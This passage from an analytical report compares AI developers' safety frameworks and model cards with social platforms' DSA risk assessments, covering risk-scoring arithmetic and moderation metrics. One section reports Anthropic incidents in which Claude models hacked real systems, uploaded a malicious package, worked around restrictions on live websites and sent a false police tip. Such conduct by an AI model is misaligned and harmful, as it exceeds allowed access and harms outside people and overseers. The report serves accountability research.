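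Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document, but this figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added. With those included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes.

SB 53's duty to explain material changes has not visibly helped readers identify them. Readers could not identify 60% of changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, but it is plausible, as Zhu argues, that it hasn't helped because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Anthropic has shown that a full list is possible by publishing marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for its largest revision, in which Zhu found 86 material changes.

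Zhu's percentages are less certain than they look. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude models assisted with the first round of coding and ran the reliability checks, so Anthropic's own models helped judge its policies and those of its competitors. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they put the share of unidentified changes at 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes. They also found that most changes to existing commitments weakened them, so the direction of the result seems more reliable than its exact size.

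None of these exercises can grade what companies send only to regulators. This is a growing problem, according to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed how 13 organisations document the effects of their models. It found that progress on public disclosure is uneven, while voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly favour private disclosure.

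*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that SB 53 and the Code both require some reporting on a company's internal use of its models but do not specify what to disclose. It proposes questions with checkable answers, such as how long models work without human direction and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Until regulators or companies adopt similar questions, developers with very different practices could describe them in equally vague terms.

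### Missing, late and thin model cards

Developers have released some models without a card. xAI released Grok 4 without one in July 2025, although it had committed in its safety framework to share its test results. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills. The final framework, published in August 2025, no longer included those thresholds.

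Other companies have explained missing safety documents with labels they chose themselves. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and told the news site TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 but did not publish a model card for it until some weeks later. In the meantime, it told TechCrunch that the release was experimental.

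SB 53 now makes this harder for large developers. Under California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, they must provide risk summaries by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The law defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, whatever the company calls it.

A model card published on time can still leave out information readers need. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used STREAM, a checklist for reporting such tests that was published after all three reports. Of the checklist's 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report included a sample question,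 a full description of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or an explanation of what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

One of their examples shows how much such details can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version, in which the model picks a single right answer. On the harder version, in which the model must pick every right answer, the test's creators measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1.

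Google DeepMind's model card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison slightly favors Gemini, because the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Even so, it gives readers a very different idea of the danger than a comparison with earlier models does.

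These were among the most detailed reports of their time, and Reed and colleagues left out companies that had published too little to compare. Newer cards may have filled some of the gaps.

### The resignation of OpenAI's lead report writer

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, made a different criticism. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson left after three and a half years and wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". Robinson thought OpenAI moved from launch to launch too quickly to leave enough room for care.

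The essay mainly criticized OpenAI's habit of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Robinson again called the culture broken in an interview with Simon (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

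This is one former employee's view, and it concerns how OpenAI works more than whether its reports were accurate. OpenAI's reply was too general to settle the matter. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its broad tests and its work with external testers. Both judgements could be right, because a company can run many tests and describe them well while leaving its staff too little time to act on the results. Outside graders could miss this problem, since it is unlikely to appear in a system card.

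### When a company reports its own failures

AI developers sometimes publish findings that make them look bad. The best recent examples are two reports by Anthropic on models that acted on real computer systems outside the company.

The first, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, and did not blame the configuration error alone, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

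The second report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

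These reports describe what happened, which model did it, what the company thinks went wrong and what it changed afterwards. Platform risk assessments rarely contain any of this, since they mostly list harms that could happen. An equivalent platform report might describe a particular week in which a recommender system pushed self-harm videos to teenagers, and give the cause and the fix.

Anthropic may have had less choice about being candid than it seems, because the systems belonged to other people, who could have discovered the intrusions and gone public first. By contrast, harm from a recommender system is spread across millions of private feeds, so only the platform can see the pattern. Anthropic also investigated itself and decided what to publish. As the Philadelphia case shows, a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

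### What a checklist can miss

A company can earn marks for including a subject without handling it well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not its quality. A developer could therefore score well for setting a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for collecting scattered test results in one format, similarly warns of "safetywashing", where developers may present a high score for complete documentation as proof that the tests were rigorous.

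Wan and colleagues gave all 13 companies a point for publishing a log of changes to their models. Zhu studied changelogs for safety frameworks and found that having one did little to guarantee that readers could tell what had changed. Microsoft, for example, listed six changes in its revised framework, but readers could have identified only three of the 21 material changes Zhu found from that list. A yes-or-no checklist would give Microsoft the same point as a company that marked every edit.

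Companies can also score higher by cooperating with the graders. Wan and colleagues found that companies did considerably better if they prepared their own reports and engaged more with the scoring team. One of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index is whether a company answered the Institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Neither is strong evidence of how carefully the company tests its models.

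Some graders have ties to the companies or rules they study. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which then came third in SaferAI's rating. One leader of the Transparency Index co-wrote the EU Code of Practice, and another member of the team joined Google after the scores were final. The researchers disclosed these ties, and SaferAI published its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42 deserved third place.

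The Future of Life Institute relies more on expert judgement, which should make it harder to earn marks with a heading alone. But it keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot see whether the seven agreed that a company deserved a C or split between a B and a D. Evidence collection for the index closed before Anthropic published its two reports, so the next panel will have to decide how to treat them under the new indicator on safety incidents. If the panel marks Anthropic down for the incidents without giving credit for the disclosure, a company that kept quiet about similar failures could get a better grade.

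## How a risk is identified and rated

A platform's risk assessment report lists what could go wrong on the service and rates each risk, for example as "low" or "high". The company uses the ratings to decide which risks need more safeguards, so a mistake in identifying or rating a risk affects the rest of the report. AI developers mostly describe a dangerous ability in advance instead, and later judge whether a new model has it. With either method, the result depends on choices that outsiders usually can't see.

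### The usual platform method

The companies begin by listing risks. Article 34 names only four broad groups of risk, and each company divides them as it sees fit. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) lists 42 "risk statements", each describing a possible harm, while X (2025) made 13 separate assessments.

The company then scores each risk for severity and probability, often from 1 to 5. A recital of the DSA suggests considering how many people the harm could affect and how hard it would be to undo. Multiplying the two scores gives the inherent risk, the level before safeguards are counted. Next, the company judges how strong its safeguards are and adjusts the score to get the residual risk, which it usually uses to set priorities.

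Platforms can't observe inherent risk directly, because no large platform runs without safeguards. Google calls its own figure "necessarily a theoretical and high-level estimate". Bernard noted in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (2024) that TikTok skipped this step in 2023 and rated only residual risk. TikTok therefore didn't have to guess how risky its service would be without safeguards, but readers couldn't see how much it thought those safeguards reduced the risk.

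### How the same facts can come out low or high

Suppose a video service has 8 million users under 18. In an average week, its recommender shows ten or more self-harm videos to 40,000 of them. On the common five-by-five grid, the company scores both the severity and the probability of this risk as 4. The figures and scores in this example are invented.

| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
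|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Probability 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Probability 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Probability 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Probability 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The inherent risk score is 4 × 4 = 16. The service has break reminders and a filter on search terms, and the company must decide how much they reduce the risk. The residual score is 12 if it thinks they remove a quarter of the risk, or 8 if it thinks they remove half. The company must also decide which scores count as "low" and which count as "high".

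| Credit for safeguards | Residual score | Lenient cut-offs (low up to 8, high from 15) | Strict cut-offs (low up to 5, high from 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12 | Medium | High |
| 50% | 8 | Low | Medium |

A company can therefore rate a risk involving the same 40,000 teenagers as low, medium or high. If it publishes only the word "low", readers can't tell whether the safeguards work well or the cut-offs are generous.

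The probability score is just as flexible. Only 0.5% of the young users see this many self-harm videos in a given week, so a company that thinks about the individual user might call the harm "unlikely" and score it 2. If it thought about the whole service, it would score the harm 5 because it happens every day. The inherent risk, before safeguards, is then 8 or 20.

### What X's arithmetic shows

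X has published more detail about how it rates risk than most platforms. Its *TIUC DSA SRA Report 2023* (2023), named after the company that ran the service in the EU, contains the full grid and its cut-offs: 1–4 is negligible, 5–9 low, 10–14 medium, 15–19 high and 20–25 critical. X rates probability by how often something happens anywhere on the platform, so a yearly event counts as "very unlikely" and a daily one as "almost certain".

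X calculates residual risk by converting the inherent risk to a five-point scale and multiplying it by a score for its safeguards, from 1 for the best to 5 for the weakest. Safeguards that X calls "defined" get the middle score, 3, which lowers a high inherent risk to medium (4 × 3 = 12) and a medium one to low (3 × 3 = 9). X said the scale takes effectiveness into account. But by its description, a safeguard need only be documented, repeatable, proactive and well understood inside the company to count as "defined", so X can lower a rating by a whole level without measuring any reduction in harm.

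The formula also gives a platform with weak safeguards a higher risk rating than the same platform with none. If the safeguards are "weak", a medium inherent risk becomes 3 × 5 = 15, which is high. A safeguard that backfires could increase risk, but here the increase is just a side effect of the multiplication.

The 2025 ratings fit the same arithmetic. X rated gender-based violence as likely and highly severe, which made it a high inherent risk. X admitted that it did not proactively look for intimate images shared without consent, but it still called its safeguards "defined", and the rating fell to medium.

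For public health and well-being, X had found no clear evidence linking some of the rule-breaking it acted on to effects on health, and wrote that the full effects "remain unknown". It therefore chose the middle probability, "possible", which led to a medium inherent risk and a low residual risk. X's uncertainty about the harm thus contributed to the low rating. If X had chosen "likely" instead, the residual risk would have been medium.

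X sorts critical and high residual risks into Tier 1, medium ones into Tier 2, and low or negligible ones into Tier 3. ECNL criticised X for not giving criteria for these tiers, which is only partly fair, since X's 2023 assessment sets out the scales and cut-offs and its 2024 assessment refers readers back to them. The bigger problem is that X blacked out most of the figures behind its judgements of probability and scale, so readers can check the multiplication but not the scores being multiplied.

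X's *TIUC DSA SRA Report 2024* (2024) uses the number of times X removed posts, suspended accounts or limited a post's reach as its main evidence for the probability of harm. These counts measure what X caught, so the apparent probability would fall if X employed fewer moderators and caught less.

### Ratings without reasons

TikTok's 2025 assessment gives the platform's effects on all fundamental rights a single residual rating of "Medium". TikTok listed the five rights it considered most relevant, but ECNL could not find out how it had chosen them or how badly the service affected each one. A joint rating of "Medium" could mean that all five rights face a moderate risk, or that the risk to privacy is severe and the other risks are minor. These two cases call for very different safeguards.

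TikTok's earlier scoring was also hard to follow. Its 2023 assessment used a severity scale from "very low" to "very high", but Bernard found that the assessment described most risks as "material", a word not on the scale. The digital-rights group EFF found no benchmark for when TikTok considers a risk successfully reduced.

YouTube said in 2025 that it had checked its list of risks against every article of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. ECNL welcomed this but could not confirm it, because the published list refers only to selected rights and does not show which right belongs to which risk. A table matching each article to a risk, or to a reason for leaving that article out, would fill only a few pages.

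Google, which owns YouTube, also gives few ratings for individual risks. On privacy, for instance, it wrote that YouTube's data practices "turn a significant inherent risk into a much lower residual risk". According to Bernard, the auditor EY recommended after the first audit that Google document its reasoning well enough for an auditor to repeat the scoring. Google promised to explain its scores better in its 2025 assessments.

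Google also found that its safeguards were generally strongest where its inherent risks were greatest, and took this to confirm that it was putting its resources in the right places. But Google produced both sets of ratings itself. If its staff assumed that the most serious risks had the best safeguards, the ratings would show this pattern even if the assumption was wrong.

Facebook's list of ways its moderation "can manifest" as harm includes removing posts that break no rule and failing to remove posts that do. ECNL criticised the list for leaving out what had actually happened. One or the other of these errors happens on every large platform every day, so the list would be true whatever had happened on Facebook. Meta could have given numbers, as YouTube did in a separate transparency report, which shows that it reversed about half of the decisions users contested in the first half of 2025.

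Meta's first published assessments of Facebook and Instagram had almost the same text, but Bernard found that the ratings differed in three of the 19 problem areas. Someone at Meta must have had reasons for rating the two services differently, and readers would have learned more from those reasons than from the shared text.

### Bad users or risky design

A company can also influence a rating by choosing what counts as the cause. Much of the text in the platforms' reports is about people who misuse the service, such as scammers, extremists and foreign agents. The DSA requires companies to consider this misuse, but it also requires them to examine their own recommender systems, advertising and other design choices, which the reports discuss in much less detail.

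*From First to Second Iteration* gave no company more than 3 out of 5 on design. Google mentioned its recommender systems mainly to say that they work safely. Even TikTok, which described its recommender more clearly than the others, disclosed no negative findings and no study of its own system.

Meta started its 2024 assessment from the premise that risks "can arise on our service when users share policy violating content", which made it likely to find risks its rules already covered. Most of its 19 problem areas matched rules it already enforced. Bernard thought this put Meta's "thumb on the scale" because the company was assessing problems it already had teams to handle. Excessive use, lost sleep and content that provokes outrage without breaking a rule hardly appeared.

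The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Advancing Platform Accountability* gives more examples from the first published reports. Snapchat did not properly assess "streaks", which reward friends for messaging each other every day and which research has linked to compulsive use. Neither Instagram's 2024 assessment nor TikTok's 2023 one covered the risk that beauty filters pose to body image, although Meta had announced that it would close its platform for third-party filters and TikTok planned to block some filters for users under 18. Pinterest, by contrast, wrote that it prevents such filters because they can change how teenagers see themselves.

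Companies sometimes have the data for a better rating. The Knight-Georgetown Institute cites an internal Instagram survey that emerged in a US lawsuit. Nearly 20% of users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexually explicit content within a week, and 13% reported an unwanted sexual advance. A survey like this is a much better basis for a probability score than a count of removed posts. The institute later compared Meta's and TikTok's assessments with the US court cases more fully in *Measuring Risk I*, and found critical gaps in what the two companies tell the public about risks and safeguards.

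Bernard found that almost half of the 40 risks on Google's 2023 list came from the design or functioning of its services, including addiction-like behaviour and biased policies. Liberties and EPD gave Google only 2 out of 5 on design, partly because they assessed how well it analysed such risks for elections and civic discourse alone. Both findings can be right, because listing a design risk is much easier than investigating it.

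X's 2025 rating for well-being shows how this affects the scores. X named addiction and reduced attention span as possible results of its design, but its evidence on probability consisted of action against posts and accounts that broke its rules on abuse, self-harm and sensitive media. Compulsive scrolling breaks no rule, so that evidence did not include it. None of the safeguards X listed specifically for this risk was aimed at compulsive use.

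In its 2026 overview, the European Board for Digital Services wrote that business models built on engagement and time spent may lead companies to make design choices that worsen systemic risks. But it wrote that nothing in the overview should count as guidance on Articles 34 and 35, so companies can still rate these risks as they did before.

### The defence that no agreed measure exists

The companies have a reasonable answer to much of this criticism. Google wrote that it had developed its method "absent regulatory guidance", and X made the same point in 2023. The DSA supplies no scale for rating risks, and there is no accepted way to compare damage to public debate with damage to children's sleep.

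Risks to fundamental rights are especially difficult to rate. Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Click, Branch, Audit*, explain that courts usually treat violation of a right as a yes-or-no question, but interference with a right comes in degrees. Removing one lawful post interferes with free expression much less than banning a newspaper does. They argue that companies should assess how serious the interference is and whether it is justified, and they designed a decision tree for doing so. The assessor names the part of the service, the people affected and the right at stake, then records each judgement. Two assessors could still disagree, but the tree would show where. So far, the researchers have tried it in workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts, using invented users.

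Fixing the measures too soon could also have drawbacks. Jóźwiak's *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework* describes a March 2025 workshop of researchers and civil society groups where some participants wanted benchmarks for risk assessments. Many others preferred an open definition of systemic risk, because a narrow one could leave out harms nobody has thought of yet. Companies might also try to meet the benchmark without reducing the harm. For example, if regulators measured self-harm content only by the number of views, a platform could lower that number without helping the few teenagers who see the most.

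This defence explains why two companies use different scales, but not why a company keeps its own scale private. X published its grid even though it had no more guidance than its competitors when designing it.

### Whether outsiders can tell that an AI model has crossed a threshold

A capability threshold in an AI developer's safety framework is a clearer commitment than a residual risk rating of "medium", because the company has said beforehand what it will do once a model reaches the threshold. But this helps outsiders only if they can tell when that has happened.

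The wording that three leading developers adopted or used in 2025 for chemical, biological and similar weapons shows how hard that is. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that applied until February 2026, set a threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Its example of a basic background was an undergraduate science degree. An outside tester would therefore know whom to recruit, but not how much help is significant.

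OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the year is fixed, a tester could compare novices given the model with novices given a 2021-style search engine. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second completed a laboratory task, OpenAI's text does not specify whether that gap of ten percentage points would be meaningful, nor does Anthropic's specify whether it would be significant.

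Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 is even harder to test from outside. It refers to "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". An outsider would need to know the scenarios and how Google estimates the harm in each.

Even the developers have had trouble deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had done so, but it applied stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule that out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July. This caution was sensible, but it means the trigger was the company's loss of confidence in its own tests. Outsiders would need to know what result would have restored that confidence, and Reed and colleagues found no such explanation in the report on Claude Opus 4.

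Laws avoid the difficulty by setting thresholds for computing power. Whether a developer used more than 10^25 operations to train a model is a matter of fact, and outsiders can often estimate it. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, because a smaller model with better training can be more capable than a larger one. The EU Code of Practice calls for developers to define risk tiers that are measurable and, in most cases, tied to capabilities. A tier that met this standard would specify the test, the people or tools to compare the model with, and the score that places a model in the tier.

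### Thresholds and methods that change

Zhu found that Google DeepMind changed its threshold for AI research from "2x" the rates of 2020–2024 to "historical rates". This removed specifics that outsiders could dispute. The old wording was also imprecise, since the number was only an example and people disagree about how to measure AI progress.

To illustrate the change, suppose AI research advanced by 1 unit a year from 2020 to 2024, by 1.6 units in 2025 and by 2.4 units in 2026. Progress in 2026 is 2.4 times as fast as in 2020–2024, so the model has crossed the old threshold, but it is only 1.5 times as fast as in 2025. Both baselines are historical, so the company could choose either.

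Companies can have good reasons to revise a threshold. They wrote the early ones before any model came near them, and some were vague or measured the wrong ability. But a company learns most about a threshold's faults when its models approach it, and that is also when it has the most to gain from moving it. For example, xAI's draft framework included cyberattack thresholds that the final version left out, and Grok 4 had exceeded them by then. Readers need both versions, and the test results under each, to judge whether a revision corrected a mistake or let the company avoid a consequence.

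Platforms also change their rating methods. In 2024, X redefined how it scored the severity and reach of harm, and warned that the new inherent ratings did not mean the risks themselves had changed. It then reported that residual risk had fallen in five areas, including hate speech and child sexual abuse material, and credited both the new method and better safeguards without saying how much each contributed. X could have separated the two effects by recalculating its 2023 ratings with the new method, much as companies restate old accounts after changing an accounting rule.

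Other platforms' assessments are also hard to follow from year to year. Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* found that many platforms were still changing their categories, their data or the weight they gave existing safeguards. None appeared fully open about its calculations.

### Harms that have never happened

Multiplying probability by severity works badly for rare, enormous harms. On the ordinary grid, a once-a-year catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5, the same as a trivial daily harm. X noticed this in 2023 and raised every risk of very high severity to at least "high". Google gives severity more weight than probability for the same reason.

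These corrections help only partly. X applied its correction to the inherent risk, so safeguards with the top score would still lower the yearly catastrophe's rating to "negligible". Because a five-point scale ends at 5, it also can't distinguish an attack that kills 50 people from a pandemic that kills 50 million.

Platforms can learn from disasters on other platforms. TikTok had never had a livestreamed mass shooting when it wrote its 2023 assessment, but other platforms had, and TikTok ran a simulation to test how its systems would respond. AI developers have no such record for the worst harms they consider. Suppose a pandemic started with a model's help would kill a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year if the annual chance is 1 in 1,000, but only 10 if it is 1 in 100,000. There is no past frequency to show which estimate is closer, and a company could defend either.

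Capability thresholds partly avoid this problem. The developer asks whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe, which it can start testing today, instead of estimating how often one will happen. But the answer leaves out much of the risk, including how many people would try, whether they could get the materials, and how many users the model has. A model that anyone can use for free is more dangerous than an equally capable one that only a few vetted laboratories can use.

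Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm" reintroduces probability, because expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that no developer had published such estimates for the risks it had modelled. Any estimate would be very uncertain, but if developers published a range and the assumptions behind it, specialists in biology or cybersecurity could identify any assumption they think is wrong.

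## How a document shows that a safeguard works

A residual risk rating depends on how much a company's safeguards reduce the risk, so readers need evidence of that reduction. Platforms' risk assessments seldom provide it, and their numbers often measure something narrower than the claim they are meant to support. AI developers' system cards contain many more test results, but a good result can mislead if the testers didn't try hard enough or the test was unlike real use.

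### What a number needs before it supports a claim

Suppose users upload a million videos to a platform in a week, and 20,000 of them break its rule against promoting self-harm. The platform's filter removes 15,000 videos, some of which don't break the rule.

| | Broke the rule | Did not break the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 12,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Left up | 8,000 | 977,000 | 985,000 |
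| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The company could truthfully write that its filter is 98.9% accurate, because it made the right decision on 989,000 of the million videos. It could also write that 80% of its removals were correct, or that it caught 60% of the harmful videos. These figures have different denominators (all videos, removed videos and harmful videos). The accuracy figure is the highest but the least useful, because a filter that removed nothing would still be 98% accurate.

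The filter removed 3,000 harmless videos (false positives) and missed 8,000 harmful ones (false negatives). Readers need both numbers because a company can usually reduce one kind of error by making the filter stricter or more lenient, but doing so increases the other.

To fill in the table, the company has to know which videos broke the rule. Nobody can check a million by hand, but trained reviewers can judge a random sample. The sample must include videos the filter left up, to find the violations it missed. It must also be large, because only about one in 123 of the videos left up broke the rule, so a sample of 1,000 of them would contain about eight violations.

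Even a reliable figure needs a comparison. A filter that catches 60% of harmful videos has improved if it caught 40% last year, but got worse if it caught 80%. For some safeguards, such as break reminders, the company can run an experiment by giving the feature to a random half of its users and comparing how long each half keeps watching.

### What successful appeals show

In its 2025 assessment, X called its measures against illegal content "robust and proactive". According to ECNL, the only figures X gave to support this were about a label that limits how widely a post can spread. Between July 2024 and June 2025, users appealed about 2% of these labels and won 1% of the appeals. X took this to mean that the labels were about 99% accurate.

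For every million labels X applied to posts, users appealed 20,000 and X reversed 200. Nobody rechecked the other 980,000. Some users who didn't appeal may have agreed with the label, but others may not have noticed it or may have thought an appeal was hopeless. If 5% of the unchallenged labels were wrong, X would have wrongly limited another 49,000 posts. X could estimate the actual error rate by rechecking a random sample of those labels.

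The figure also leaves out posts that should have had the label but didn't, and it covers only one of X's tools. ECNL found no data on how well X's automated detection worked or how often its moderators made mistakes elsewhere. The Commission's decision on AliExpress also discussed reliance on a single metric.

In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 decisions that users contested, or 51%. By X's reasoning, YouTube's moderation would be only 49% accurate, which is just as unfounded. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so contested decisions are probably worse than average. The reversals would be about 2.5% of all decisions if YouTube had made 10 million, and about 25% if it had made one million. A high reversal rate may even be a good sign, if it means the company takes appeals seriously.

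TikTok's figures seem to contradict each other. It reported that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate across all EU languages, yet in the first half of 2025 it received over 3 million complaints and reinstated about 1.3 million items, or 43%. ECNL criticised TikTok's risk assessment for not discussing this discrepancy.

Both figures can be true, because the 98% refers to all automated decisions and the 43% only to contested ones. An accuracy of 98% would allow for 1.3 million mistakes if TikTok had made at least 65 million automated decisions. It probably made many more. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) counted 646.1 million TikTok moderation records over eight months of 2024. At that pace, the reinstated items would be about 0.3% of half a year's decisions. This is only a rough check, since the years differ and the records cover all kinds of restrictions,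 including decisions by human moderators.

The 98% could still be wrong or uninformative. To judge it, a reader would need to know:

- whether TikTok checked a random sample, and whether that sample included videos it had left up;
- who decided what the right answer was;
- how many of the successful appeals were against automated decisions, which ECNL could not find out;
- whether the figure is an average or holds for each language. If a language made up 1% of videos and the filter were right only 70% of the time in it, the average would fall by less than a third of a percentage point.

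Instagram was more careful. It published the share of automated removals that it later reversed, and called this only an approximate indicator of accuracy because "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". ECNL wanted Instagram to explain why it would restore a post it had been right to remove, and to say how many errors it never corrected. The measure also covers only wrongful removals, so a filter that removed very little would score very well.

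### Why a count of removals is not enough

Platforms often cite the number of items they removed as evidence that a safeguard works. TikTok's 2025 assessment emphasises proactive removals, those TikTok made before anyone reported the content. ECNL cites ten pages on which TikTok calls the rate of these removals "a positive indicator of the efficacy" of its moderation.

To see the problem, suppose a platform removes 500,000 illegal videos one year and 700,000 the next.

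| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal videos uploaded | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Removed | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Missed | 500,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Share caught | 50% | 35% |

In this invented table, removals rose by 40%, but the platform missed more than twice as many videos. If it published only the second row, readers might think its safeguards had improved.

The proactive share has the same weakness, because it is a share of the videos the platform removed, not of all illegal videos. If the platform found 690,000 of the 700,000 videos it removed before anyone reported them, it could advertise a proactive share of almost 99% while missing 65% of the illegal videos. The share also rises when users report fewer videos. Teenagers who seek out self-harm videos, for example, may be unlikely to report them.

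ECNL asked for the total amount of illegal content, the number of wrongful removals and the amount of illegal content that went undetected. A platform could estimate the total and the undetected amount by having reviewers check a random sample of views. Sampling views instead of videos gives more weight to widely watched videos, which matter more when they are harmful.

### Checking the reports against moderation records

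Tessa and colleagues compared what platforms wrote in their risk assessments about the European Parliament elections of 6–9 June 2024 with the moderation decisions they recorded at the time. Platforms reported taking special measures to protect the vote, including closer monitoring, dedicated teams and new automated tools. The DSA requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, so any large change in moderation should be visible there.

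Tessa and colleagues analysed 1.58 billion records from the EU's eight largest social media platforms (Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube), covering 1 March to 31 October 2024. They measured how many decisions each platform made per day and how long it took to act after a user posted something. They compared the months before the vote, the weeks from then until the European Parliament elected the Commission President on 18 July, and the months after that.

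The researchers found no meaningful change around the elections. On most platforms, the number of decisions rose somewhat faster in the middle period, but the differences were modest. The researchers also considered whether platforms had dealt with election posts late, and found no general sign of it. Only one of the eight sharpest peaks they examined had a clear link to the elections. It came on 11 September, when LinkedIn acted against a batch of comments containing election misinformation that users had posted several weeks earlier.

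This is weaker evidence of inaction than it may seem. TikTok submitted an average of about 2.6 million records a day, so removing an extra 20,000 election videos a day would have raised its total by less than 1%. LinkedIn submitted only about 1,200 a day, so even a few hundred extra decisions would stand out. LinkedIn also labelled its records specifically as concerning elections or civic discourse.

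Other platforms' labels were less helpful. On average, platforms explained 41% of decisions with a catch-all reason, that the content was outside the scope of the service. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn left every optional field empty. Some records were wrong, including over 12,000 from TikTok on a single day that dated the decision before the post. X reported acting with no delay and almost no automation, although it mostly acted against deepfakes, which are hard to find by hand.

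Tessa and colleagues acknowledge that platforms may have taken preventive measures that leave no record. Their study is therefore good evidence that outsiders could not confirm the platforms' claims, but not that the claims were false. A platform could have let readers check its claims by publishing how many election-related decisions it made each week, along with the same figures for a few ordinary months.

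### How system cards test models and safeguards

System cards report two kinds of test that readers can easily confuse. A capability test measures what a model could do for someone with bad intentions, such as solve problems in a virology laboratory. A low score is reassuring, so the error to worry about is underestimating the model. A safeguard test measures how often the model or its filters block harmful requests. The main concern there is overestimating the protection, because a high score is the reassuring result.

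Developers should therefore run these tests on different versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a fairly clear example. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for general use and Mythos has fewer, for approved users. Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Mythos with the safeguards off and tested the filters on Fable.

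Testing with or without product instructions can change which model looks safer. When Anthropic sent harmful requests without any product instructions, 94.67% of the new model's responses were harmless, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. With the instructions used on the claude.ai website, the new model scored 99.53% and Opus 5 scored 98.54%. A customer who builds a product directly on the model may need the results without instructions, while a user of the website needs the results with them.

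Anthropic also looked at both kinds of error in its filters against hacking. The filters flagged practically every harmful example in the test set. They blocked less legitimate defensive work than the previous Fable model's filters, but more than Opus 5's. These results are more informative than a count of blocked requests, but Anthropic used another AI model to decide which work was legitimate, so any mistakes by that model affect them.

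This card isn't typical of the industry, since most companies in the 2025 Transparency Index published no evaluation of their safeguards.

### What a test with no failures proves

A safeguard that never fails in testing may still fail in use. If it has no failures in n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

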